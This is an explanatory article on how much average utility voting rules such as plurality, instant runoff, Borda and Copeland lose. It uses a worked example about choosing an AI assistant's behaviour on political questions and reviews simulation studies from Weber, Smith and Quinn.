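# How much utility voting rules lose, and what that means for setting AI behaviour by public preference

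## Utility regret and the voting rules it compares

Utility regret is how much worse off a group ends up, on average, because its voting rule did not choose the best option. The idea belongs to social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into one decision. Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet founded the field in eighteenth-century France, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951.

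Voting rules lose utility because ballots may record a voter's favourite option or full ranking, but not how much the voter stands to gain or lose. Someone who slightly prefers one candidate fills in the same ballot as someone who dreads the other. The vote can therefore choose an option that pleases many people a little and hurts others a lot. Researchers have estimated this loss for political elections since the late 1970s. More recently, they have applied the same measures to AI systems, whose developers must decide how a model should behave when the public disagrees about it.

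### How a choice of AI behaviour is an election

An election needs options, voters and a way of counting votes. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) asked what these would be for a language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants.

The simplest options are a handful of candidate responses to one prompt. An option can also be a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses. Language models already answer with some randomness, and any single fixed answer to a controversial question will omit something that matters to one side. Options can also be written principles, as in constitutional AI, where the developer supplies a list of principles and a model uses them to criticise and revise answers. Conitzer and colleagues also considered treating every possible setting of the network's internal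 parameters as an option, but set this aside because nobody could make sense of such a list. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) uses written statements as the options and applies ordinary voting rules, such as plurality, to them.

Ideally, everyone the system will affect would vote. Developers cannot ask everyone, and so far they have taken judgments largely from workers on crowdwork services such as Mechanical Turk. Some of those affected, such as small children, would need someone else to vote for them. An unrepresentative sample can lose utility under any voting rule. To isolate the loss that comes from the rule itself, the examples below assume that everyone affected votes, and does so sincerely.

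A developer can apply a voting rule without meaning to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a reward model to people's comparisons of answers and trains the AI to score well on it. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) treats this as a form of voting in which the loss function, the formula that training minimises, determines the voting rule.

### Average utility, regret and distortion

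Suppose 100 people have to choose how an assistant handles contested political questions. It can decline to discuss them, set out both sides, or take a position. Each person's utility for an option is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the option is for them.

| | Decline | Both sides | Take a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 35 people | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 25 people | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
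| Average utility | 0.45 | 0.775 | 0.50 |

If uᵢ(x) is the utility of option x for person i, the average utility of x among n people is

U(x) = [u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)] / n.

For Both sides this gives (40 × 0.7 + 35 × 0.7 + 25 × 1) / 100 = 0.775, the highest of the three. The utility regret of a rule that chooses option w is the gap between the best average and the average of w:

regret = max U(x) − U(w).

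A rule that chose Decline would have a regret of 0.775 − 0.45 = 0.325. The same subtraction works for any method of combining competing claims. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) applies it to a single person, with weighted priorities instead of voters.

One election shows little about a rule, so researchers usually draw many elections at random from a stated probability model and average the regret over them. The result is the rule's Bayesian regret. It depends on the model as well as on the rule, and on the scale of the utilities, which makes raw figures hard to compare across studies. Voter satisfaction efficiency, which older papers call social utility efficiency, deals with the scale by using a winner drawn at random as the baseline:

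efficiency = 1 − (Bayesian regret of the rule / Bayesian regret of a random winner).

A rule scores 100% if it always picks the best option, 0% if it does as well as picking at random, and below 0% if it does worse. Picking one of the three options above at random yields an average utility of 0.575, a regret of 0.2. If every election looked like this one, a rule that always chose Decline would score 1 − 0.325/0.2, or −62.5%.

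Distortion dispenses with the probability model. Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced it in 2006, as Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, recount in their survey. It is a ratio, and it takes the worst case:

distortion = the largest possible value of max U(x) / U(w),

where the search runs over every set of ballots and every assignment of utilities that fits those ballots. A distortion of 1 is perfect. In the example the ratio for Decline is 0.775/0.45, about 1.72, but that is the ratio in one election, and the distortion of a rule that can choose Decline here is at least that large and possibly much larger.

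Ratios and differences can make the same loss look very different. If average utility falls from 0.02 to 0.01, or from 0.9 to 0.45, the ratio is 2 in both cases, but the regret is 0.01 in the first and 0.45 in the second. A high distortion figure may therefore come from an electorate that had almost nothing at stake.

Metric distortion is a version for preferences that can be represented as distances. Voters and options are points in a space, such as a political spectrum from left to right, and a voter's distance from the winner measures how much they dislike the result. The ratio is now the total distance to the winner divided by the smallest total distance to any option, again in the worst case. This rules out many extreme utility assignments, because voters who are close together must be at similar distances from any given option.

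### What each rule chooses

Under plurality, each voter names one option and the most-named option wins. Decline gets 40 votes, Take a position 35 and Both sides 25, so Decline wins with a regret of 0.325, even though the other 60 voters put it last. It would lose a head-to-head vote against either of the other options by 60 to 40, which makes it a Condorcet loser. Borda noticed that plurality can elect such an option, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*.

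A two-round runoff holds a second vote between the two options with the most first-choice votes, here "Decline" and "Take a position". The 25 people whose favourite was "Both sides" value "Take a position" at 0.6 and "Decline" at 0.2, so they vote for "Take a position", which wins 60 to 40.

Instant runoff, also known as ranked-choice voting, needs only a single ballot. Voters rank the options, the option with the fewest first places is removed, and each of its ballots passes to the next option ranked on it. This repeats until one option remains. According to Flanigan and Volić (2026) in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, the English lawyer Thomas Hare described the multi-winner system it came from, the single transferable vote, in the 1850s. In this example, Both sides is removed first because it has only 25 first places, although no voter ranks it last. Take a position then beats Decline,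 so both kinds of runoff have a regret of 0.275. They improve on plurality only slightly because they remove Both sides, the best option, before comparing it with any other.

The Borda count uses the whole ranking. On each ballot, an option earns one point for every option ranked below it. "Both sides" earns two points from each of the 25 voters who rank it first and one from each of the other 75, for a total of 125. "Take a position" earns 95 and "Decline" earns 80.

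The Copeland rule chooses the option that wins the most head-to-head majority votes. "Both sides" beats "Decline" 60 to 40 and "Take a position" 65 to 35. An option that beats every other option head-to-head is called a Condorcet winner, and Copeland always chooses it when one exists.

| Rule | Chosen option | Average utility | Utility regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Decline | 0.45 | 0.325 |
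| Two-round runoff | Take a position | 0.50 | 0.275 |
| Instant runoff | Take a position | 0.50 | 0.275 |
| Borda count | Both sides | 0.775 | 0 |
| Copeland rule | Both sides | 0.775 | 0 |

Borda and Copeland can elect different candidates. Flanigan and Volić give an election with eleven voters and four candidates in which one candidate is the Condorcet winner and so wins under Copeland, a second wins the Borda count by 20 points to 19, and a third wins under instant runoff.

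Some elections also have no Condorcet winner. Conitzer and colleagues describe 23 voters who rank three options so that A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. No option beats both of the others. Copeland produces a three-way tie, instant runoff chooses A, and Borda chooses C.

Maximal lotteries are a rule built for such circles. For each pair of options, take the margin m(x, y), the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. The rule then assigns each option a probability p(x) such that, for every option y,

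Σ p(x) · m(x, y) ≥ 0.

This means that no other option has a net majority over the lottery. Among the 23 voters, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7, so the lottery chooses A with probability 3/11, B with probability 7/11 and C with probability 1/11. Option C, the Borda winner, is the least likely to be chosen because it beats only A and loses to B, which gets most of the probability. When there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always chooses it. In the political assistant example, that option is Both sides.

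The example favours Borda, Copeland and maximal lotteries because of the utilities it assumes. Suppose the groups of 40 and 35 people valued Both sides at 0.1 instead of 0.7. Nobody's ranking changes, so every rule makes the same choice as before. But the average utility of Both sides falls to 0.325, which makes Take a position the best option at 0.50. The two runoffs now have no regret, while Borda and Copeland each have a regret of 0.175. Both sides is the best option only if those 75 people value it above one third, and their rankings don't show whether they do.

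### The limit of all rankings

Voting rules can lose utility even when there are only two options. Suppose 51 people value X at 0.6 and Y at 0.5, and 49 people value X at 0 and Y at 1. Majority rule picks X, 51 to 49. The average utility of X is 0.51 × 0.6 = 0.306, and that of Y is 0.51 × 0.5 + 0.49 × 1 = 0.745. The regret is 0.439, more than plurality's regret in the three-option example above. With two options, every rule from the previous section reduces to majority rule, so they all lose the same amount.

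A rule that chose Y here would do no better in general. The same 51-to-49 ballots could come from an electorate in which the 51 value X at 1 and Y at 0, while the 49 value X at 0.5 and Y at 0.6. X then averages 0.755 and Y only 0.294, so choosing Y would lose 0.461. Anshelevich and colleagues make the point with an exact tie, in which half the voters are nearly indifferent, valuing each option at about 0.5, and the other half value *b* at 1 and *a* at 0. A rule that chooses *a* obtains a third of the utility available from *b*. A coin toss between X and Y would have an expected regret of about 0.22 in the first electorate, half of what majority rule loses there, but it would also lose 0.23 in the second, where majority rule loses nothing.

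Majority rule still has a formal justification. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that, for two options, it is the only rule that accepts every possible set of votes, treats voters alike, treats options alike and responds positively to changes of vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* also gives a utilitarian argument, the Rae–Taylor theorem, which shows that majority rule maximises expected utility when everyone has the same amount at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that when stakes differ, total utility is highest under a weighted majority, in which each person's vote counts in proportion to their stake, meaning how much their utility differs between the two options. In the X and Y election, the 51 people who prefer X have a stake of 0.1 each, or 5.1 in all, and the 49 who prefer Y have a stake of 1 each, or 49 in all. Y wins the weighted vote by 43.9,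 which divided by 100 people gives the regret of 0.439.

With more than two options, a ranking gives some indication of how strongly a voter prefers one option to another, since a voter who puts several options between X and Y probably sees a larger difference than one who ranks them side by side. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, shows that the Borda count uses this information, because its choice between two options may depend on how many others each voter places between them. However, the size of the gap also depends on which options are listed. Adding five near-identical phrasings of one answer would widen the gap between the options ranked just above and below them, without changing how strongly anyone prefers one to the other.

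Voting theory mostly does not ask people for their utilities, though that would be the obvious remedy. Anshelevich and colleagues explain that people can compare options far more easily than they can put a utility on each. Even if everyone could, adding up the utilities would assume that one person's 0.7 means the same as another's.

### Whether different people's utilities are comparable

Many economists have denied that one person's utility can be meaningfully compared with another's. Lionel Robbins influentially defended this ordinalist position in 1932, arguing that a person's choices show only an order of preference, and that nothing observable shows how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. Arrow agreed, writing that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". If that is right, the figure of 0.439 is meaningless, and we can say only that 51 people prefer one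 of X and Y and 49 prefer the other.

The economist John Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, separates comparisons of levels (is Ann better off than Ben?) from comparisons of differences (would Ann gain more from this than Ben would lose?). Regret, like a utilitarian sum, requires only comparisons of differences. Adding 0.3 to all of one person's utilities raises every option's average by the same amount, so regret doesn't change. Doubling that person's utilities, however, counts them twice. Measuring regret therefore requires a common unit but not a common zero. Measuring distortion also requires a common zero, because distortion is a ratio, and adding a constant changes it. For example, adding 1 to everyone's utilities in the X and Y election leaves regret at 0.439 but lowers the ratio between the two averages from 2.43 to 1.34.

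*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) gives the best-known argument that a society should add or average utilities. The argument starts from choices under risk. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that if a person's preferences among gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions, we can assign utilities to outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. This gives differences in utility a meaning. If the 40 people who favour Decline value Both sides at 0.7, they would be indifferent between Both sides for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of Decline and a 30% chance of Take a position.

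Harsanyi then assumed that society's preferences among gambles meet the same consistency conditions, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. It follows that social utility W is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + a constant.

Because society is indifferent whenever all its members are, W can depend only on the list of individual utilities. For each person and for society, a gamble's expected utility is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, so W must preserve these averages and therefore must be linear. If W also rises whenever somebody gains and nobody loses, the weights it puts on individual utilities are positive.

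A second argument by Harsanyi leads to equal weights. In it, an observer must choose a society in which he has an equal chance of being each member. If he maximises his expected utility, he maximises the members' average utility. Harsanyi notes that, with a fixed population, this is the same as maximising the sum.

The theorem is only a partial answer to the ordinalists, because it shows that social welfare is a weighted sum of utilities but does not fix the weights. Anyone can rescale one person's utilities and adjust the weight to match, so the common unit must come from outside the theorem. The observer can supply equal weights only because he can already compare being one person with being another. Arrow and Rawls objected that these utilities merely express attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. A person who hates risk and a person who enjoys it could benefit equally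 from an outcome and still have different utility functions.

Harsanyi's reply on comparability itself was more modest. He argued that people's utilities differ because of their constitution, education and experience, and that if the same psychological laws govern everyone, each person's utility is one common function of circumstances and personal characteristics. We know that function poorly and will make mistakes, above all about people from backgrounds unlike our own, but there is still something to estimate. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, takes a similar position and proposes a natural unit, the smallest increment of happiness a person can perceive, which is an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. Lehtinen, in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, argues that such comparisons are legitimate in the theory of voting in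 particular.

These replies seem sufficient for large and familiar differences. Few people doubt that a broken leg matters more to the person who has it than a mild irritation does to a bystander. But Harsanyi conceded that comparison may fail for cultural pleasures, such as an esoteric abstract art whose admirers may or may not enjoy it as much as they claim. Preferences about how an assistant should talk about politics are arguably closer to the art example than to the broken leg.

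In practice researchers choose one of two conventions. The first is a fixed scale, on which everybody rates options from 0 to 1 with the same verbal descriptions at the ends. This preserves differences in how much people have at stake, if they interpret the descriptions the same way. The second is normalisation, which rescales each person's utilities to a common size. The distortion literature usually makes each person's utilities add up to 1, and *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) treats this as equivalent to leaving utilities unrestricted and normalising the welfare sum. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) points out that some such restriction is necessary for rankings to provide useful information about total utility, because otherwise one voter with enormous utilities could outweigh everyone else and this would not be visible in the rankings.

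The way utilities are normalised can change how much regret a voting rule appears to have. If each person's utilities must add up to 1, the X and Y election barely changes, with averages of 0.278 and 0.722. If instead each person's worst option counts as 0 and the best as 1, the 51 lukewarm supporters of X are treated as valuing it at 1 and Y at 0. X then averages 0.51 and Y averages 0.49, so majority rule has no regret. The loss disappears because this rescaling gives everybody the same stake. One can defend that as a kind of equality, similar to one person, one vote, but it is then a political principle rather than a measurement of how much each person gains. The choice matters less in the example of the political assistant, where Both sides has the highest average under either rescaling.

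In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that the preferences people state may not track value or welfare, so their sum may be the wrong target for an AI system however well we compare them. They propose that developers instead follow standards that suit the system's role and that the people concerned have negotiated and agreed on. This objection doesn't change the definition of regret, which concerns how good an option is for people rather than what they say about it. But it casts doubt on nearly all the figures researchers use to calculate regret, because those figures come from what people say or choose.

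### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 shows that no method of combining everyone's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet five conditions at once. This is narrower than the claim that no voting rule is any good, which the theorem is often taken to prove. The first condition is that the method must work for every possible combination of individual rankings. Second, the group ranking must be complete and free of cycles. Third, if everyone prefers x to y, the group must too. Fourth, the group's order of x and y must depend only on how individuals order those two, a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Fifth, there must be no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always prevail. Conitzer and colleagues note that a similar theorem covers rules that return only a winner.

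Every ranking rule therefore violates some condition, and the familiar ones usually violate independence. Under plurality, Decline beats Take a position 40 to 35 when Both sides is also on the list. If Both sides is removed and nobody changes their opinion, Take a position beats Decline 60 to 40. A developer who drafts the list of candidate behaviours can thus change the outcome by adding or removing one that will not win.

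Arrow's theorem does not forbid maximising average utility, because it covers only rules that take rankings as inputs. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that adding the strength of each person's preferences does not help if the measurements cannot be compared between people. If they share a unit, choosing the option with the highest total utility satisfies the counterparts of all five conditions. This solution therefore depends on interpersonal comparison, which Arrow thought meaningless.

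The theorem is also less restrictive for some electorates. It requires a voting method to handle every possible combination of rankings, but Flanigan and Volić observe that many of these are unrealistic in actual elections. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority comparisons cannot form a cycle if the options lie along a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from a favourite point. The hundred people in the example fit this pattern, with the option Both sides between Decline and Take a position. Their majority comparisons therefore form a consistent order, but plurality and the runoffs still fail to choose the option at the top.

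Arrow's theorem also doesn't measure how much utility a rule loses. A dictator drawn from the 40 people who favour Decline would satisfy every condition except non-dictatorship, and the group would lose 0.325 in average utility. The Borda count violates independence but loses no utility in the same election. The impossibility result doesn't apply to the vote between X and Y, which has only two options. Majority rule meets all of Arrow's conditions there, but its regret is 0.439.

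## Simulated elections, 1978 to 2017

Arrow's theorem shows that every ranking rule must break some condition. To find out how much utility a rule loses, researchers need an electorate whose utilities they know, and no real electorate will do. *Why we can't use humans to measure Bayesian Regret of election methods*, a page published by the Center for Range Voting, gives the main reasons. People share no unit for reporting happiness, they may lie about it or not know it, and elections are too rare and expensive to supply much data. Researchers therefore invent the voters and simulate the elections:

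1. Draw a utility for every voter and every option from a stated probability model.
2. Turn each voter's utilities into a ballot. Honest voters rank the options in order of utility, while strategic voters may not.
3. Find the winner under each voting rule.
4. Work out the utility regret of each winner.
5. Repeat many times and average the results to get each rule's Bayesian regret.

The vote on the political assistant went through the first four steps once, with utilities picked by hand. The studies below reach different results mainly because they make different assumptions about what voters want (step 1) and how they vote (step 2).

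### Why the Borda count suits independent voters

Robert Weber (1978), in *Comparison of Public Choice Systems*, used a very simple model of what voters want. Each voter's utility for each option is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely and every draw independent of the others. This model is simple enough to solve with algebra. Weber's measure, which he called effectiveness, is the voter satisfaction efficiency that a rule approaches as the number of voters grows. A GitHub user, endolith, in *Some quotes from Weber (1978) "Comparison of Public Choice Systems"*, transcribed his formulas. With m options, they are

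plurality: √(3m) / (m + 1)

Borda count: √(m / (m + 1)).

The table below also includes a rule under which each voter names half of the options.

| Number of options | Plurality | Name half the options | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.65% | 81.65% | 81.65% |
| 3 | 75.00% | 75.00% | 86.60% |
| 4 | 69.28% | 80.00% | 89.44% |
| 5 | 64.55% | 79.06% | 91.29% |
| 10 | 49.79% | 82.99% | 95.35% |
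| No limit | 0% | 86.60% | 100% |

With two options, all three rules amount to majority rule, which captures about 82% of the possible gain. As the number of options grows, plurality gets worse and Borda gets better. *Election Simulator 3000*, an open-source program, produces almost the same figures by simulation, including 75.1% for plurality and 86.5% for Borda with three options.

Borda does well here because its points match the utilities expected at each rank. If a voter's utilities for five options are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the highest is 5/6 on average, the next 4/6, and so on down to 1/6. These steps are equal, like those between Borda's 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, so adding up Borda points is equivalent to adding up the best available guess of each voter's utility. The guess improves with more options, since an option that a voter ranks 200th out of 1,000 almost certainly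 has a utility close to 0.8. A plurality ballot shows only which option the voter ranks first.

The same reasoning gives the best rule for other distributions. Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, recount a result by Boutilier and co-authors, which is that average utility is highest, in expectation, if each rank earns points equal to the expected utility of the option in that place:

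points for rank k = E[U₍ₖ₎],

where U₍ₖ₎ is the utility of a voter's k-th favourite option. No other way of choosing a winner from rankings does better on average, whatever the number of voters. The proof assumes that voters draw their utilities independently from the same distribution, and that this distribution does not favour any option in advance. Apesteguia and co-authors showed that the best points are Borda's when the utilities are independent and uniform. Pivato found that Borda is also very likely to choose the best option under a variety of other distributions. These are results about averages, and Armstrong and Mattei note that Borda's distortion, its worst case, has no upper limit.

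Borda is not always the best scale, however. Suppose a voter's four options have expected utilities of 0.9, 0.85, 0.8 and 0.1. The best points would then be nearly equal for the top three, and Borda's even steps would exaggerate the differences between them. With normally distributed utilities, the departure from Borda is smaller. *The Best Rank-Order Voting System versus Range Voting*, by the mathematician Warren Smith (2008), proves that Borda is the best ranked rule for three options under that model, but not for four or more. With four options, the expected utilities lie about 1.03 and 0.30 standard deviations above the mean and the same distances below it, so the outer steps are slightly larger than the middle one.

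In Weber's model, the choice of rule also matters less as the electorate grows, which the efficiency percentages don't show. Over n voters, an option's average utility has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of √(1/(12n)), and the best of five options is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The average loss per person from picking at random is therefore 0.075 with 20 voters but 0.0034 with 10,000, because the voters' independent tastes almost cancel out in a large electorate. Plurality loses about 0.0012 with 10,000 voters. An efficiency of 65% means the same share of the possible gain in both electorates, but the possible gain is much smaller in the larger one.

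### Smith's comparison of 31 voting systems

Two studies in the 1980s extended the method. Robert Bordley (1983), in *A pragmatic method for evaluating election schemes through simulation*, compared six well-known systems and concluded that approval voting seemed a good choice for mass elections. Approval voting lets each voter name as many options as they like, and the most-named option wins. Samuel Merrill (1984), in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, also placed voters and candidates in a space of political positions. He varied the number of voters, candidates and dimensions, and how widely the candidates were spread relative to the voters.

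Merrill scored each rule on utility and on how often it elected the Condorcet winner. The Borda count, Black's rule and Coombs's rule did well on both. Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. Coombs's rule is a form of instant runoff that removes the option with the most last-place rankings. Plurality did badly, while two-round runoff, instant runoff and approval voting had mixed results, mostly in between.

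*Range voting* (Smith, 2000) reported a much larger study. Smith criticised Bordley and Merrill for assuming that all voters are honest. He also noted that Merrill reported 100% efficiency for two-candidate elections, where majority rule should lose some utility, and suspected a fault in Merrill's program. Smith's simulation compared 31 systems, including deliberately bad ones such as picking the winner at random. He preferred score voting, which he called range voting. Each voter gives every candidate a number on a fixed scale, and the candidate with the highest total wins.

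Smith drew utilities in several ways. In the simplest, they were independent and uniform, as in Weber's model. In another, each voter and each candidate took a position between −1 and 1 on every issue. To find a voter's utility for a candidate, he multiplied their positions on each issue, summed the products, and added a random amount. He combined six such models with electorates of 5 to 200 voters and fields of two to five candidates, making 144 settings, and ran at least 666,666 elections for each.

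The next table gives Smith's results for five candidates and honest voters. He added up regret over all voters, so the loss per person is the first column divided by 20 and the third divided by 50. Plurality's 0.486, for example, is a loss of 0.024 for each voter. Efficiencies are the same whether regret is totalled or per person. Shentrup calculated most of those below in *Range voting produces the highest voter satisfaction index*.

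| Rule | Total regret, 20 voters, random utilities | Efficiency | Total regret, 50 voters, two issues | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score voting | 0.049 | 96.7% | 0.054 | 94.7% |
| Borda count | 0.131 | 91.3% | 0.101 | 90.0% |
| Copeland rule | 0.188 | 87.5% | 0.142 | 85.9% |
| Approval voting | 0.206 | 86.3% | 0.165 | 83.5% |
| Instant runoff | 0.323 | 78.5% | 0.238 | 76.3% |
| Two-round runoff | 0.427 | 71.6% | 0.311 | 69.1% |
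| Plurality | 0.486 | 67.6% | 0.379 | 62.3% |
| Random winner | 1.502 | 0% | 1.005 | 0% |

With random utilities, replacing plurality with instant runoff removes about a third of the regret, and replacing it with Borda removes nearly three quarters. The figures for plurality and Borda are close to Weber's limits of 64.6% and 91.3%, which suggests that the program worked as intended. The gap between the rules widens as candidates are added. With two candidates, every rule in the table except the random winner has a regret of 0.142. With five, plurality's regret is more than three times as high, while Borda's is almost the same.

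Score voting has an advantage in this test because its ballots record nearly the same numbers that the test adds up to find the best option. It still loses a little utility with Smith's honest voters because they stretch their scores to fill the scale, which gives a voter who barely cares as much influence as one who cares a great deal.

Smith was an advocate of score voting by 2005, when he co-founded the Center for Range Voting, which campaigns for it. But he published his program, so others could check it. Score voting had the lowest regret in all 144 settings, but the order of the other rules varied. *Why range voting is "uniquely best" among all common proposals*, a page from the same campaign, reports that Borda falls well down the ranking in many of Smith's other tables.

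To simulate voters who misjudge their own interests, Smith also added random errors to their utilities before they voted. The errors had a standard deviation of 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 voters and five candidates, efficiency fell to about 26% for score voting, 25% for Borda, 22% for instant runoff and 19% for plurality. The order stayed the same, but the gap between best and worst shrank from 29 percentage points in the first table to 8. If voters know little about what is good for them, even the best rule in the comparison can recover only a small part of the possible gain.

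### The tie between plurality and instant runoff

When Smith made all his voters strategic, plurality and instant runoff had the same regret, 0.915 with random utilities and 0.611 with two issues. Both figures correspond to an efficiency of about 39%.

The tie follows from his assumptions about how strategic voters behave. They have seen a poll that names two frontrunners. Under plurality, they vote for whichever frontrunner they prefer. Under instant runoff, they rank that frontrunner first and the other last, with the remaining candidates in honest order between them. The two frontrunners therefore receive all the first-place votes, and instant runoff eliminates everyone else. Both elections become a majority vote between the same two candidates.

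Smith proved that if there are no ties, the same thing happens under Copeland and several other rules, and he called the theorem "very damning testimony" against these alternatives to plurality. In his simulation with 20 voters, where ties are common, Copeland's regret was somewhat lower, at 0.754.

But the theorem applies only if everybody votes this way, and under instant runoff many voters would have no reason to. Someone whose favourite is sure to lose early can safely rank it first, because the ballot then passes to their next choice. Demoting the favourite helps only if the favourite might otherwise eliminate the voter's preferred frontrunner and then lose to the other frontrunner. Smith programmed three strategies for the Borda count, and its efficiency with random utilities ranged from 20% to 53% depending on the strategy. The 20% figure comes from the strategy he used for instant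 runoff, whereas Shentrup's comparison uses the 53% figure.

An even bigger problem is that Smith always made the first two candidates on his list the frontrunners in the poll, whatever utilities the computer had drawn, so the poll contained no information about which candidates were popular. Once the utilities are drawn, some candidates are more popular than others, and a poll of those voters would tend to show it. Smith argued that his method lost nothing, because his models treated all candidates alike and a poll could therefore put them in any order, but the candidates are alike only before the utilities are drawn.

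Smith's strategic plurality election is therefore a majority vote between two candidates picked at random. He simulated that procedure separately, and its regret matches to four decimal places. We can also estimate the efficiency without a simulation. Picking two of five candidates at random and keeping the better one would achieve 48.5% of the possible gain. Majority rule achieves 81.65% of what a perfect choice between two would, and multiplying the two gives 39.6%, against 39.1% in Smith's results. Most of the lost utility comes from ignoring three of the five candidates at random.

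Jean-François Laslier's *In Silico Voting Experiments* (2010) does not simulate strategic plurality, because Laslier saw little point in simulating a result that depends so heavily on voters' starting beliefs. Any candidate except a Condorcet loser can win if voters believe the race is between that candidate and a rival it would beat.

### Quinn's electorates and polls

Jameson Quinn, a graduate student in statistics, revised how both voters and polls were modelled in simulations for the Center for Election Science. The Center reports the results as voter satisfaction efficiency. Quinn's voters belong to a separate cluster for each group of issues, so two people might share a cluster on social policy but not on foreign policy. Voters in some clusters care more about those issues than voters in others do. A voter's utility for a candidate falls as the distance between their positions grows.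 A simulated poll of the voters determines the frontrunners.

The next table compares the published efficiencies from the Center for Election Science with Smith's figures for random utilities. For rules that elect the Condorcet winner, the table uses Copeland from Smith's study. Quinn tested Schulze and Ranked Pairs, which resolve cycles differently from Copeland.

| Rule | Smith, honest voters | Smith, strategic voters | Quinn, across levels of strategy |
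|---|---|---|---|
| Score voting | 96.7% | 79.0% | 84% to 96% |
| Condorcet rules | 87.5% | 49.8% | 86% to 98% |
| Approval voting | 86.3% | 79.0% | about 89% to 95% |
| Instant runoff | 78.5% | 39.1% | 79% to 92% |
| Plurality | 67.6% | 39.1% | around 75% |
| Borda count | 91.3% | 53.3% | can fall below 0% |

In Quinn's results, Condorcet rules at their best do better than score voting, and instant runoff does much better than plurality. Spenser Kearns started a thread, *Voter Satisfaction Efficiency* (2017), to ask why these results differed from Smith's. Quinn replied that one of Smith's models kept all candidates close to a tie, and that Smith chose frontrunners arbitrarily, while Quinn's poll tended to pick out candidates who would do well in an honest vote. Quinn also used different strategies for some rules. Smith replied that the changes sounded like improvements.

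The first reason applies to Smith's issue model too. That model multiplies positions, so voters on opposite sides cancel out and the candidates all have similar average utilities. A moderate candidate gains nothing on average from being in the middle. In Quinn's model, utility depends on distance, so a central candidate is usually close to more people and has a higher average utility. That candidate also tends to win head-to-head votes, so a rule that elects the Condorcet winner will often elect the best candidate as well.

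Cycles, which leave no Condorcet winner, are also much rarer in models of this kind. In *Disagreement of Counting Methods in Simulated Ranked Preference Elections*, Calia and Sivek found a Condorcet winner in only about 58 to 62% of elections when every ranking was equally likely, but in 95% or more when voters ranked candidates by distance in two or three dimensions. Quinn's electorates are closer to the distance-based ones. The Center for Election Science gives the share of elections with a cycle as about 2% in one place and generally 5 to 15% in another.

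Quinn also sorted his elections by type. In almost half, the Condorcet winner also had the most first places, so any reasonable rule would choose well. About 9% were what he calls a "center squeeze", in which the Condorcet winner comes third in a contest among the three strongest candidates and instant runoff tends to remove it too early. The political assistant example is a center squeeze, with Both sides as the squeezed option. If such cases make up only 9% of elections, that example makes instant runoff look worse than it is. Smith objected that the types overlap and that Quinn assigned each election to the first one that fitted, so the labels may be misleading.

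Later work supports the Condorcet rules, although not unanimously. *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules* reports a consistent gap between Condorcet rules and all others, with plurality and instant runoff doing worse on every measure. In a peer-reviewed study, Wolk, Quinn and a third author measured both efficiency and how much a single voter could gain by voting strategically. They recommend STAR voting, in which voters score the candidates and the two with the highest totals enter a majority runoff using the same ballots. They report that, compared with plurality, every alternative they tested greatly reduced voters' need to consider whether a candidate could win. A Condorcet rule, a form of approval voting with a runoff, and STAR reduced it most.

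Smith himself later found a model in which Condorcet rules beat score voting. In an email announcing the result, Smith warned that the ranking in such cases seemed to depend sensitively on how the model was defined. Across Weber's, Merrill's, Smith's and Quinn's studies, plurality consistently does poorly when voters are honest, and instant runoff beats it in every study that includes both. Whether Borda or a Condorcet rule ranks higher depends on whether the simulated voters have independent preferences or positions spread around a centre.

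### Whether strategic voting always raises regret

*Bayesian Regrets shown graphically* quotes the writer William Poundstone on Smith's simulations: "Every system produced less regret when the voters were honest." The tables in Smith's paper support this for three or more candidates, but the claim isn't true of elections in general.

The political assistant is a counterexample. With honest votes, plurality chooses Decline and has a regret of 0.325. Now suppose that a poll names two frontrunners and everyone votes for the one they prefer:

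| Frontrunners in the poll | Winner | Utility regret |
|---|---|---|
| Decline and Take a position | Take a position, 60 to 40 | 0.275 |
| Decline and Both sides | Both sides, 60 to 40 | 0 |
| Both sides and Take a position | Both sides, 65 to 35 | 0 |

Strategic voting lowers the regret whichever two options the poll names. Decline wins the honest vote only because its opponents split between two alternatives, and strategic voting lets them combine their votes. Even Smith's uninformative poll would help here, with an average regret of 0.092. It raised regret in his simulations because, in a typical five-candidate election, the harm from ignoring three candidates outweighed this benefit.

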